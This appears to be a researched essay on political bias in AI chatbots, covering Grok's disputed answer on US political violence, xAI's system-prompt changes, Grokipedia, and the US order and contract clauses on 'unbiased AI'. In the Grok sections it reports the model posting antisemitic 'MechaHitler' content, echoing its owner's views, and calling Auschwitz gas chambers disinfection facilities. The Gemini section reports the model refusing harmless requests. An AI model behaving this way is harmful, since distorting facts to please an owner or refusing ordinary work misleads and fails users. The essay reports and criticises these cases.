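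Western models were more positive about figures associated with human rights and inclusion. Chinese models favored those associated with state stability and economic control, and were harsher on people the Chinese government regards as dissidents. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favored progressive figures while Grok leaned toward conservative nationalism, and Alibaba's Qwen was more international in outlook than Baidu's Wenxiaoyan. One weakness of the method is that each model graded its own descriptions, so a bias against a politician could also skew the grade, but that would hardly produce such a consistent pattern by country.

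De Bie told Dolan that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved", because any description has to emphasize some things over others. He would rather have governments protect competition between models than enforce a political standard. His argument is persuasive when applied to how warmly a model should describe a dissident, and it counts against both Beijing's standard and Washington's. It doesn't apply to whether the camps in Xinjiang existed, which a chatbot from any country can get right or wrong.

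## Grok and the answers its owner called false

In June 2025 Elon Musk declared in a post that a political answer from the chatbot Grok was false, and he promised a correction. Chinese regulators do the same with a test standard. Musk's company xAI builds Grok, which replies to users publicly on X, the social network he owns.

A few days earlier, a gunman had killed Melissa Hortman, a Democratic state legislator in Minnesota, and her husband. Gizmodo's *Elon Says He's Working to 'Fix' Grok After AI Disagrees With Him* (2025) reports that a pseudonymous X account posted about "the violent Democrat Party" and another user asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok answered that the data suggested right-wing violence had been "more frequent and deadly", citing the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, and the 2019 mass shooting in El Paso, Texas, as examples.

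The rest of the answer, quoted in The Independent's *Elon Musk calls Grok answer a 'major fail'*, was fairly cautious. It described left-wing violence as rising but less lethal and often aimed at property, mentioned surveys in which both sides increasingly justified violence, and included the caveat that definitions of violence vary. Musk gave no figures in his reply: "Major fail, as this is objectively false. Grok is parroting legacy media."

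Another user then asked Grok whether it agreed with him. Grok said it didn't fully agree and cited 267 right-wing incidents with 91 deaths since 2016, compared with 66 left-wing incidents with 19 deaths.

### Counting political violence

Those four numbers are real, but Grok gave the wrong dates for them. They match a Washington Post analysis from April 2021, republished as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The rise of domestic terrorism is fueled mostly by far-right extremists* (2021). The Post used a database kept by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a nonpartisan think tank in Washington, and the Post's figures ran from 2015 to January 2021. Grok gave the wrong starting year and left out the most recent four years. The starting year matters because a white supremacist murdered nine Black worshippers at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, in June 2015, and a count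 that starts in 2016 shouldn't include them.

Musk had a point about the legacy media, since Grok probably got the numbers through a newspaper. But the ranking he called false holds up in newer data. CSIS's *Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (2025) covers attacks and plots from 1994 to July 4, 2025, in which people outside government planned violence for political ends and meant it to affect a wide audience. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Politically Motivated Killers* counts only murders.

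*Correctly Assessing Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (Just Security, 2025), a critique of the CSIS study, gives yearly averages from the study's data. *American Political Violence Highest in Decades* (Outside the Beltway, 2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report on CSIS's figures for all of 2025, which cover attacks and plots against the government.

| Source and period | What it counts | Left-wing | Right-wing |
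| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSIS, past decade to July 4, 2025 | Deaths | 13 | 112 |
| Just Security, yearly average over the same decade | Attacks and plots | About 4 | About 20 |
| CSIS, first half of 2025 | Attacks and plots | 5 | 1 |
| Outside the Beltway, all of 2025 | Antigovernment attacks and plots | 10 | 8 |
| Outside the Beltway, all of 2025 | Deaths | 1 | 3 |
| Cato Institute, 1975 to 2025 | Murders | 68 | 363 |

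The start date changes the size of the gap more than its direction. Cato's total includes the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, in which a right-wing attacker killed 168 people. Right-wing murders outnumber left-wing ones by 5.3 to 1 with the bombing and by 2.9 to 1 without it. The ratio is 3.5 to 1 when counting only from 2008.

In the first half of 2025, CSIS recorded five left-wing attacks and plots and one right-wing attack, the first time in more than 30 years that left-wing incidents outnumbered right-wing ones. Right-wing violence still caused more deaths, because the right-wing attack killed Hortman and her husband and the left-wing incidents killed nobody. CSIS published these counts in September, three months after Musk's post, and the user had asked Grok about the years since 2016.

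A single case can also change counts this small a lot. Just Security points out that CSIS left out the case of a 17-year-old, active in neo-Nazi circles online, who was accused of killing his mother and stepfather as part of a plot to assassinate Trump. Including it would have doubled the number of right-wing incidents for that half-year.

The largest arguments are about which acts to count. CSIS excluded more than 20 attacks on Tesla cars and facilities between January and April 2025, classing them as economic vandalism. Including them would raise the left-wing count for the half-year from 5 to more than 25, compared with 1 for the right. Tesla is Musk's company, so he had reason to notice these attacks. Over the decade, though, they would bring the left-wing total to only about 60, while the right-wing average was 20 a year.

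CSIS also leaves out most riots. In *The Difficulty of Coding Terrorism*, Byman and McCabe (2025) defend their study's rule by saying that riots are usually spontaneous, but they acknowledge that conservatives have criticized it for leaving out the property destroyed during the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests. This is the best available argument for Musk's view. Someone who counts a burned shop as political violence, and counts each shop separately, could reasonably rank the left as more violent in 2020. The argument doesn't apply to deaths. Cato looked at the 19 most prominent killings during those riots and found that most of the dead were looters shot by police or property owners, or victims of ordinary crime.

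CSIS evidently tightened its criteria between 2021 and 2025. Its 2021 database listed 980 incidents since 1994, including 25 left-wing ones in 2020. The 2025 version covers a longer period but lists only 750, including eight left-wing ones in 2020. Right-wing incidents outnumbered left-wing ones in both versions.

After choosing which attacks to count, researchers have to classify the attackers. The El Paso gunman and the one who killed ten people in Buffalo, New York, in 2022 combined white supremacy with environmentalism, a traditionally left-wing concern. Byman and McCabe classed both as right-wing. Almost nobody would class them as left-wing, but doing so would shift 33 deaths and still leave more attributed to the right than to the left, 79 to 46.

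Violence over the war in Gaza is harder to classify. CSIS labels it "ethnonationalist", although the attackers' hostility to Israel's conduct is often a left-wing position. Counting the killings of two Israeli Embassy workers in Washington in May 2025 as left-wing would raise the left-wing death toll from 13 to 15.

Conservatives also accuse the researchers of bias. The Washington Examiner's *Liberals rely on skewed studies to claim right-wing violence is more common* (2025) argues that such studies pick convenient cases, misrepresent motives and leave out important events. Cato corrected some errors in its early versions after readers and other scholars objected, adding or removing attackers responsible for 21 murders, but the shares barely changed. Four people who classified Cato's attackers separately agreed 95.7% of the time. Agreement doesn't show that the categories are fair, but Cato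 publishes its disputed cases, so critics can reclassify them and recalculate the shares.

Other researchers avoid the left–right division. Zoschak and Keneally (2026), in *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US*, counted 74 incidents with links to extremism or online radicalization. They found no clear motive for 32 and attributed another 16 to online subcultures that promote violence for its own sake, so asking whether the left or the right was more violent in 2025 ignores most of these incidents. Incidents tied to traditionally left-wing causes rose from two in 2024 to seven in 2025, and three incidents were white supremacist. Two of the seven left-wing incidents concerned the Israel–Hamas war, which CSIS would have put in a different category.

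"More deadly" was a checkable claim, and it was true by a wide margin for the period the user asked about. "More frequent" was true of terrorist attacks and plots as CSIS defines them, but that result depends on leaving out riots and vandalism. "More violent", the user's phrase, has no agreed measure, and Grok's answer included that caveat.

Besides the dates in the follow-up, some parts of the answer needed correcting, though Musk did not object to any of them. The Capitol riot is a poor example of "significant fatalities", because police shot one of the five people who died during or just after it, and medical examiners did not rule any of the other deaths a homicide. The remark about surveys was even weaker. Cato describes research by Ryan Kennedy, a political scientist at Ohio State University, who asked people what they had in mind when they told pollsters they supported political violence.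 Many were thinking of court orders or resistance to a dictator.

### The instructions xAI changed

xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, so outsiders can follow some of what the company did next. It began publishing them in May 2025, after Grok spent hours bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an employee's unauthorized change to the prompt.

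On July 6, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were "well substantiated". Both instructions are defensible as written, since newspaper opinion is often slanted and a rude statement can still be true. But the prompt didn't define "well substantiated", so Grok had to decide which claims qualified.

Two days later, Grok praised Adolf Hitler as an effective leader, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI withdrew the instruction about political incorrectness and apologized. In a July 12 statement, it blamed a change to the software that passes instructions to Grok on X, not the underlying language model. It said the change had restored old instructions for 16 hours, including one to "tell it like it is" without fear of offending the politically correct and another to match the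 tone of the post Grok was answering. Grok then copied the views of extremist users, according to xAI.

This explanation is plausible, because an instruction to match a user's tone would be harmless in a conversation about football but terrible in one with a neo-Nazi. xAI evidently believed it, since The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that on July 15 the company restored a prompt allowing politically incorrect answers. Still, both the July 6 prompt and the older instructions encouraged Grok to treat offensiveness as a sign of honesty, without giving it a better way to tell whether an offensive claim was true.

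On July 11, xAI told Grok to be more independent and "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". Around the same time, users noticed that the new Grok 4 model sometimes looked up Musk's opinions. According to an AFP report published by SpaceDaily, Grok reviewed his posts before giving a one-word answer about whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. On the New York mayoral election, it noted that one candidate's proposals "could conflict with Elon's vision". AFP found that Grok consulted Musk's views only for certain questions. xAI explained that the model had reasoned that, as xAI's product, it should match the company's views. The company changed the prompt to tell it not to.

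Besides writing system prompts, xAI employs people, whom it calls tutors, to write and rate answers for training. *Business Insider* reported in February 2025, from internal documents and interviews, that xAI had told tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Neither phrase has a settled meaning, so a tutor who follows the guidance has to decide which answers are woke, and the model learns from that decision. The public can't see these ratings, and undoing their effect would take more than editing a prompt.

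### Forty-one questions, several versions

The New York Times tested how changes to Grok's system prompt affected its answers. According to The Decoder, reporters used xAI's developer interface to ask Grok 41 political questions written by NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. They ran Grok with the system prompts xAI had used on different dates, which recreated its earlier behavior.

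By July 11, Grok's answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. According to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. Musk had complained mainly that Grok was too "woke", a word people usually apply to social issues, so his correction moved some answers on those subjects in the opposite direction from the one he wanted.

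This method isolates the effect of the instructions well, but it shows less about what xAI changed through training, and it measures political lean rather than accuracy. The individual answers show more clearly what xAI was correcting. The answer about Western civilization comes from WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025), and the others come from The Decoder.

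| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer | Kind of claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which side has been more violent since 2016? | Declined to say "without neutral statistics" | The left, which has been "associated with more violent incidents" | Empirical, once someone defines "violent" |
| What is the greatest threat to Western civilization? | Misinformation and disinformation | Low fertility rates | Value judgment, with a forecast attached |
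| How many genders are there? | "Potentially infinite" | Two | Definitional |

On political violence, xAI's changes made the answer worse. By CSIS's count, right-wing incidents since 2016 outnumber left-wing ones by about five to one, so Grok made an unsubstantiated claim under a prompt that called for well-substantiated ones. The earlier refusal is also odd, because the May 16 version declined a question that Grok answered on X a month later. A chatbot's response to the same words can vary with chance, what it finds online and the surrounding conversation, so a single changed answer is weak evidence. The 41 questions together are much stronger evidence.

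Musk had disliked Grok's first answer about the threat to Western civilization and promised to "fix that by morning". Fertility rates and the spread of false stories can both be measured, but which of them threatens a civilization more depends on what a person values in it and on guesses about the future, so the first answer was not an error. The new answer was in line with Musk's long-standing worry about falling birth rates.

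The answer to the question about gender depends on whether the word refers to biological sex or to how people identify. A biologist can explain why human reproduction involves two kinds of sex cell, but that doesn't settle how many genders there are for someone who uses the word to mean how people identify. Grok's later answer treated one definition as a scientific result and dismissed the alternative as "subjective fluff".

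### The argument about inherited bias

xAI says that it wants Grok to be politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking". Musk gave his diagnosis in December 2023, a month after Grok's launch, when users complained that it sounded as progressive as its rivals. The internet on which Grok was trained, he wrote, was "overrun with woke nonsense". On this view, a model picks up its politics from journalists, academics and activists, who write a great deal, and a developer who leaves it alone is choosing their politics. Telling the model to distrust the media is then a way to undo a bias that was there already.

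The premise has support. Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every training set they examined. Rozado tested Grok soon after its launch and placed it on the left. Grok's answer on political violence also shows how a model can repeat a newspaper's figures years later, without their dates, as if they were current.

But a claim isn't false just because its source is biased. To correct Grok's answer about violence, xAI would have had to look at the attacks themselves. Those who have done so include libertarians at Cato and a research agency within the US Department of Justice. The agency's 2024 report, which Cato cites, counted 520 people murdered by right-wing extremists since 1990 and 78 by left-wing ones. Cato's count and the agency's both seem unlikely to have come from woke text on the internet.

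Climate science is a further test because the evidence on its central question is settled. In Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*, the climate scientist Andrew Dessler says that Grok's third version promoted fringe views that earlier versions had not. Asked about the change, Grok replied that xAI had tried to make it politically neutral, which "could amplify minority views like climate skepticism". A chatbot can't reliably report how it was trained, so this reply is weak evidence about the cause. Dessler's observation is better evidence that the answers changed. If he is right, Grok had become more balanced between the two political sides but less accurate about the climate.

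The Times also tested a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without these editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The Decoder concludes that xAI's deliberate choices caused the public Grok's slant. Musk could reply that ChatGPT and Gemini lean left, so resembling them doesn't prove neutrality. That would be a fair objection to the word "neutral", but it wouldn't explain why the public version said that the left had been linked to more violence.

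### Grokipedia

A few days after his post about political violence, Musk wrote that xAI would use Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding what was missing and deleting errors, and then train Grok on the result. He also asked X users to send in "divisive facts", by which he meant politically incorrect but true statements. In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia of roughly 885,000 articles that Grok had written or adapted, as an alternative to Wikipedia.

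For *What did Elon change?* (2025), Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech collected nearly all of Grokipedia and compared it with Wikipedia. Much of Grokipedia's text closely followed Wikipedia's, even in many articles that didn't credit Wikipedia. The two differed most on elected officials and controversial topics. Grokipedia also cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable or have blacklisted, and it linked dozens of times to the conspiracy site Infowars and the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront.

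Musk's supporters would object that Wikipedia's blacklist can't be used to judge Grokipedia, which was meant to replace the judgment of Wikipedia's editors. That complaint is reasonable, and Triedman and Mantzarlis partly met it by also using quality ratings from outside scholars, which gave a similar result. A link to Stormfront also doesn't make an article false, since an honest history of neo-Nazism might need one. The study establishes that Grokipedia has looser standards for sources than Wikipedia, which it borrows from.

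Taha Yasseri and Saeedeh Mohammadi compared articles from among Wikipedia's most heavily edited pages with their Grokipedia counterparts and found that Grokipedia's were much longer and had fewer references per word. That makes them harder to check, whatever their politics. In November 2025, PolitiFact similarly described Grokipedia as a spin-off of Wikipedia "with less care to sourcing, accuracy".

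An encyclopedia written by a chatbot is a poor tool for correcting that chatbot. If Grok has a date wrong, it can repeat the wrong date in a Grokipedia article, and a later version trained on that article will have one more source for the error. Other companies' models can pick up the mistake too. In January 2026 *The Guardian* reported that ChatGPT had begun citing Grokipedia in some of its answers.

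### Grok since July 2025

xAI has since replaced the models that the Times tested. The Brookings quizzes and the study by Buyl, De Bie and colleagues both set Grok apart from its main American rivals as the more conservative model. They compare Grok with other companies' models, so they can't show how much of the difference came from the changes of July 2025, or whether the leftward movement on abortion and discrimination lasted.

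Musk has therefore got at least part of the political shift he wanted. There is much less reason to think that Grok became more truthful, and it has made serious errors. In November 2025, in a widely shared post in French, Grok wrote that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been designed for disinfection against typhus. Documents, physical remains and the testimony of survivors and perpetrators all show that the Nazis built them to murder people. Grok later wrote that the post was wrong, and French prosecutors added it to an existing investigation of X.

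## The US order against "woke AI" and the contract terms that carry it out

Musk could change Grok because he owned the company that made it, whereas the US government can set conditions on the leading chatbots it buys access to. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which restricts the large language models that federal agencies may buy. In it, Trump argued that ideology built into a model can make its output less accurate, and that the government must not buy models that sacrifice the truth to an agenda. He also wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private market, so the order covers only federal purchases.

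### The two principles

Agencies may buy only models built in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles". The truth-seeking principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The ideological neutrality principle requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas ..." (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

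The exception is sensible, because an official who asks for a speech in favor of a higher minimum wage should get one, and nobody would mistake it for a neutral briefing. But the exception is broader than that, and also lets vendors comply by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. xAI already published the prompts that told Grok to distrust the mainstream media, so it could argue that agencies could see the slant. The general requirement that the tool be neutral would still weigh against that argument.

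The ban on encoding judgments also applies only to what developers do intentionally. Ceron and colleagues' results suggest that most models pick up their political lean in pre-training, and a developer who left that lean alone would arguably not have encoded a judgment. Rozado plainly did encode one when he built RightWingGPT.

### The Gemini images

Trump's order gives three examples of what he wanted to prevent. In the first, a "major AI model" changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures. The order doesn't name the model, but the description matches Google's Gemini, which began generating images of people in February 2024. Within three weeks, users were sharing its pictures of a Black Founding Father and a female pope, as well as the Black and Asian people in Nazi uniform it produced when asked for German soldiers in 1943. Google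 stopped Gemini from generating images of people on February 22.

Gemini passed users' requests to Imagen 2, a separate image generator. These generators learn from captioned pictures, many of them from the internet, and without correction they tend to exaggerate stereotypes, for instance by drawing nearly every chief executive as a white man. OpenAI had this problem with DALL-E 2 in 2022. It changed the system so that a request for a firefighter would produce people of different races and sexes, and users worked out that the system was adding words such as "female" or "Black" to their requests. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, told *The Washington Post* that Gemini might be doing the same. Google did not describe its mechanism in detail.

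Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's account on February 23. He wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because users around the world who ask for a picture of football players, for example, may well want a range. But the tuning had "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Gemini had also become far more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests. Raghavan called the results "embarrassing and wrong".

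Trump and Google agree that training for diversity caused the pictures. Trump says Google put diversity ahead of accuracy, while Raghavan says Google forgot to make an exception. Google had an obvious motive to call it an oversight, but that is also the more likely explanation, since it's hard to see why any company would want pictures of Black Nazi soldiers. The oversight suggests that Google's testers looked carefully for stereotypes but barely checked for diversity where it would be inaccurate.

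The race of the Founding Fathers is a settled empirical matter, so people on both sides of politics could correctly call these pictures an error, even though they would disagree about why the pictures were bad. Conservatives objected that Google had written white people out of their own history. A progressive could object that showing a mixed group of delegates at the Constitutional Convention hides the fact that women and Black Americans had no seat there, and that the picture of the soldiers put people the Nazis despised in Nazi uniform.

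Facts don't settle the part of the dispute about what Gemini should draw when someone asks for "a doctor". Its pictures could match the doctors who work in the user's country, match the world's population, or show every group equally often. Each option is a value judgment about what a picture is for, and Google would have had to make one even if Gemini's pictures of Vikings had been accurate.

Trump also cited a model that refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for people of other races. This is unequal treatment rather than a false statement, and paired prompts can detect it. In his last example, a model's answer was that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Almost everyone would reject that answer, but it is a moral judgment, so no evidence could show it to be inaccurate.

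An agency could reject the Viking pictures under the truth-seeking principle alone, without deciding whether diversity is a good cause. However, it might have trouble applying the order to pictures, because the order defines a large language model as one that generates "natural-language responses". The budget office later told agencies to apply its guidance to image generators only where practicable.

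### A neutrality rule that names one side's ideas

In the order's opening section, Trump calls DEI "one of the most pervasive and destructive" ideologies and lists what he says it includes in AI. Objecting to some of the items is uncontroversial, such as distorting facts about race or sex, or discriminating on either basis. But the list also includes the "incorporation of concepts" like critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism.

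These concepts contain empirical claims as well as values. Unconscious bias is the idea that people hold attitudes they aren't aware of. Psychologists still dispute how well tests for such attitudes predict what people do, so under the truth-seeking principle a model should describe that question as open. Claims about "systemic racism" usually combine empirical claims with values. Researchers can measure a racial gap in mortgage approvals and look for its causes, but people who accept the same results may disagree about whether a gap that nobody intended should count as racism.

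The word "incorporation" makes this worse because it could mean endorsing a concept or just using it. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced intersectionality in 1989, partly by analyzing a lawsuit against General Motors. Before 1964, the company had hired white women and Black men but no Black women. The court would not let the plaintiffs combine race and sex discrimination claims. A model can't explain Crenshaw's criticism of that ruling without using the concept, and a cautious vendor could reasonably wonder whether a good explanation would count as a violation.

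The order demands neutrality between ideologies and, in the same sentence, gives one side's program as its example of dogma. Its defenders can fairly reply that "such as" means other dogmas count too, that the best-known failures of 2024 did come from progressive tuning, and that governments often write rules in response to the latest failure. But Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" earlier in the month Trump signed the order, and the order doesn't mention this failure on the other side. Officials who read the order for guidance have to guess what right-wing bias looks like, because its example is of left-wing bias.

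### The budget office's memo

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, had 120 days to turn the order into instructions and took three weeks longer. OMB director Russell Vought (2025) repeats both principles almost word for word in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04), but leaves out "such as DEI". The order still stands, so the omission doesn't change what Trump told agencies to avoid, but it gives them a version of the rule that favors neither side on its face.

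Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a "card" summarizing how the developer trained and tested the model, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. For more sensitive uses, such as a chatbot that serves the public, an agency can also request the system prompt, a description of the output filters, any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign government, and the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics. Vought did not require a particular test or set a passing score. He noted that the principles won't matter equally for every use, and that truth-seeking will probably be more relevant than neutrality for a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents.

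This approach avoids making federal officials write a list of correct political answers, but it leaves vendors largely to assess themselves. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, points out that the memo sets no minimum level of detail for the documents and, unlike an earlier OMB memo on buying AI, doesn't require an independent evaluation. The model card for xAI's Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias". Hickok also objects that users' complaints would go to the vendor, which has an interest in ignoring them. This is only partly right, because Vought separately gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to set up a process for their own staff to report bad outputs.

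In the memo, Vought told agencies to describe the requirements in their contracts as "material to eligibility and payment", so that an agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. That wording could also expose a vendor to a fraud claim if the vendor knowingly lies about its compliance. The memo expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB extends it.

### What a contracting officer has to do

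The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter dated May 8, explains to the department's contracting officers how to carry out Vought's memo. Contracting officers are the officials with the authority to sign and enforce federal contracts.

The officer first determines whether a planned purchase includes AI and records the answer in the file. If it does, the office that wants the product completes an impact assessment, which rates the system as low, moderate or high impact and covers civil rights, privacy, security and bias testing. A high-impact system, such as one that helps decide who gets a loan, needs written agreement from the department's chief AI officer as well as legal and cybersecurity reviews. The officer handling the purchase then checks that the request for bids sets minimum accuracy levels and asks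 for a plan to test for and reduce bias. Finally, the officer adds a standard clause to the contract. The officer should also add the clause to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest when the department extends them.

None of this requires the officer to judge a model's politics. That judgment comes later, if the department believes a vendor has broken the clause. The department can then send the vendor a written notice with a deadline for repairs. If the vendor misses it, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the vendor's performance history or end the contract.

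The Energy Department wrote its own definition of neutrality, which doesn't mention DEI. By default, a model must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". This is much more even-handed than the order, but it goes too far if taken literally. The belief that vaccines cause autism is a viewpoint, and a truthful model will always disfavor it. The clause also requires accurate outputs, so an officer would presumably excuse that answer. But it has no rule for when accuracy should outweigh neutrality, and an officer with strong views about climate policy might be less willing to excuse some accurate answers.

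Contractors must also test for "ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias". Demographic bias means treating people differently based on traits such as race or sex, so supporters and opponents of DEI could both want that test. The clause describes the test questions as "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined", so it is unclear who writes them.

The letter has large gaps because it exempts national security systems and, until the department issues further guidance, the contracts under which outside organizations run its national laboratories. It also tells officers that AI systems must follow guidance from NIST's risk framework, which the White House has told NIST to rewrite.

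### Three versions of the GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the government use, so its wording matters more than any single department's. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause released in March, forbade AI systems to favor "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion", restoring the example that Vought had dropped. It also omitted the order's exception for judgments that users can see, so disclosing a slant would no longer have protected a vendor.

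Under the draft, GSA could test a system at any time with its own questions, without having to show them to the vendor. Keeping the questions secret prevents developers from training a model to pass the test, but a vendor that failed would have no way to check whether GSA had found a false answer or just disliked a true one. If GSA ended the contract over the principles, the vendor would also have to pay to remove the system.

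After complaints from industry, GSA published a revised draft on June 17. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the two drafts. GSA removed the reference to DEI and narrowed the clause to language models that process government data. It also agreed to reveal its test questions if it cited bias when acting against a vendor. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) adds that GSA would have to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for cause.

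The June draft was stricter on neutrality. It required vendors to "ensure" compliance, whereas previously they had to make "commercial efforts" to comply. It also listed ways a vendor might introduce ideology, including through its choice of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* quotes a further duty to check a model's outputs regularly against "verified factual sources". GSA didn't say who would verify these sources, which might matter to vendors because official sources can change, as the government's own vaccine page did in November 2025.

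In late September, GSA issued a final clause in place of the June draft, which never took effect. It issued the clause as a "class deviation", which lets an agency use new contract terms before completing formal rulemaking. The clause has been mandatory for the relevant new contracts since October 19, 2026. The law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) reported that GSA planned to add it on November 6 to its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of long-term contracts open to agencies across the government. As of December 2026, formal rulemaking, with another round of public comments, is still to come.

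*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA cut most references to the "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Vendors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritize "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". The order had asked for historical accuracy, but GSA dropped the word "historical", which recalled the Gemini pictures.

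| Document | What the vendor or model must do | Wording on ideology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive order, July 2025 | Be truthful and neutral | "Ideological dogmas such as DEI" |
| OMB memo, December 2025 | The same, through contract terms and documents | "Ideological dogmas" |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Make "commercial efforts" to comply | "Ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" |
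| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | Comply, test for bias and repair it | Any "political party, ideology, or viewpoint" |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | "Ensure" compliance | "Ideological dogmas" |
| GSA final clause, October 2026 | Use "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy | "Unsolicited ideological content", as something GSA may test for |

GSA's clause retains mostly the truth-seeking principle. Neutrality remains in the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", where the word "unsolicited" keeps part of the order's exception for judgments that a user prompts. The government can also suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed a suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem.

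### Enforcement

Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government a model that isn't truth-seeking are "pretty harsh". As of March 2026, Hickok had seen no such repercussions. A coalition that included Hickok's organization, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had warned OMB that buying Grok violated the order, citing Grok outputs that made claims about "white genocide" and questioned the number of people murdered in the Holocaust. The administration kept expanding its use of Grok, including on a Defense Department platform that more than 3 million military and civilian personnel use. Some military uses may fall under the exemption for national security systems, but civilian agencies can buy Grok too. Since March 2026, no case of a vendor losing a contract or a payment under the principles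 seems to have become public.

The main developers already had contracts when Vought issued his memo, and he told agencies to change those only "to the extent practicable". Some of the penalties are also very small because the prices are so low. In September 2025 xAI agreed to supply Grok for 18 months at $0.42 per agency, so an agency could withhold only 42 cents. GSA's final clause limits a vendor's liability for removal costs to 25% of the order's value, or about ten cents at that price. Losing access to government users would matter far more to a vendor than either penalty.

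The government has shown that it can drop an AI company quickly. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes an order in early 2026 for all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Defense Department had demanded the right to use the company's model for "all lawful purposes", and the two sides could not agree. The dispute was about how the military could use the model, not whether its answers were neutral.

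No enforcement case is public, so nobody outside the government can say how an official would interpret "ideological dogmas". Agencies haven't identified any answer that a vendor had to change, and there is no evidence that the order has altered any model.

### Contractors, critics and replies

The order can be defended without its list of concepts. Civil servants have to serve people of every party, and it is reasonable to expect the same of software that drafts their letters and summarizes the public's complaints. Officials usually can't see how a developer trained a model, so it is prudent to ask for the system prompt and test results before buying. Critics accept much of this. Hickok calls the principles "great" ones to aim for. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Will (2026, *‘Hallelujah’*) that she wants the government to evaluate models for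 bias.

McSherry objects that she doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means, and fears it could become code for refusing to work with certain vendors. Companies that sell to the government had raised a similar objection to the June draft. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) described "neutral, nonpartisan" and "ideological dogmas" as subjective terms that no vendor could test for, and predicted that enforcement would vary between contracting officers. It asked GSA for objective criteria or an established evaluation method.

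Defenders can answer that officials and courts manage to apply common contract terms like "reasonable", and that paired prompts give measurable results. Both points are partly right, but courts have had centuries to work out what "reasonable" means in particular trades, and nobody has done that for a chatbot's neutrality. Paired prompts still require someone to choose the sides and decide how large a difference is too large. A more precise clause would also depend on those choices, but it would include them in its text, so a vendor could find out in advance whether its model complied.

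The coalition similarly objected to the June draft's requirement that a model "must be truthful". Every current model sometimes states falsehoods, so every vendor would have been in breach from the start. The coalition proposed "commercially reasonable efforts" instead, and GSA's final wording is close to that. The change was an improvement because a vendor that tests its model and corrects mistakes can meet the new standard, and the government can still act against one that doesn't.

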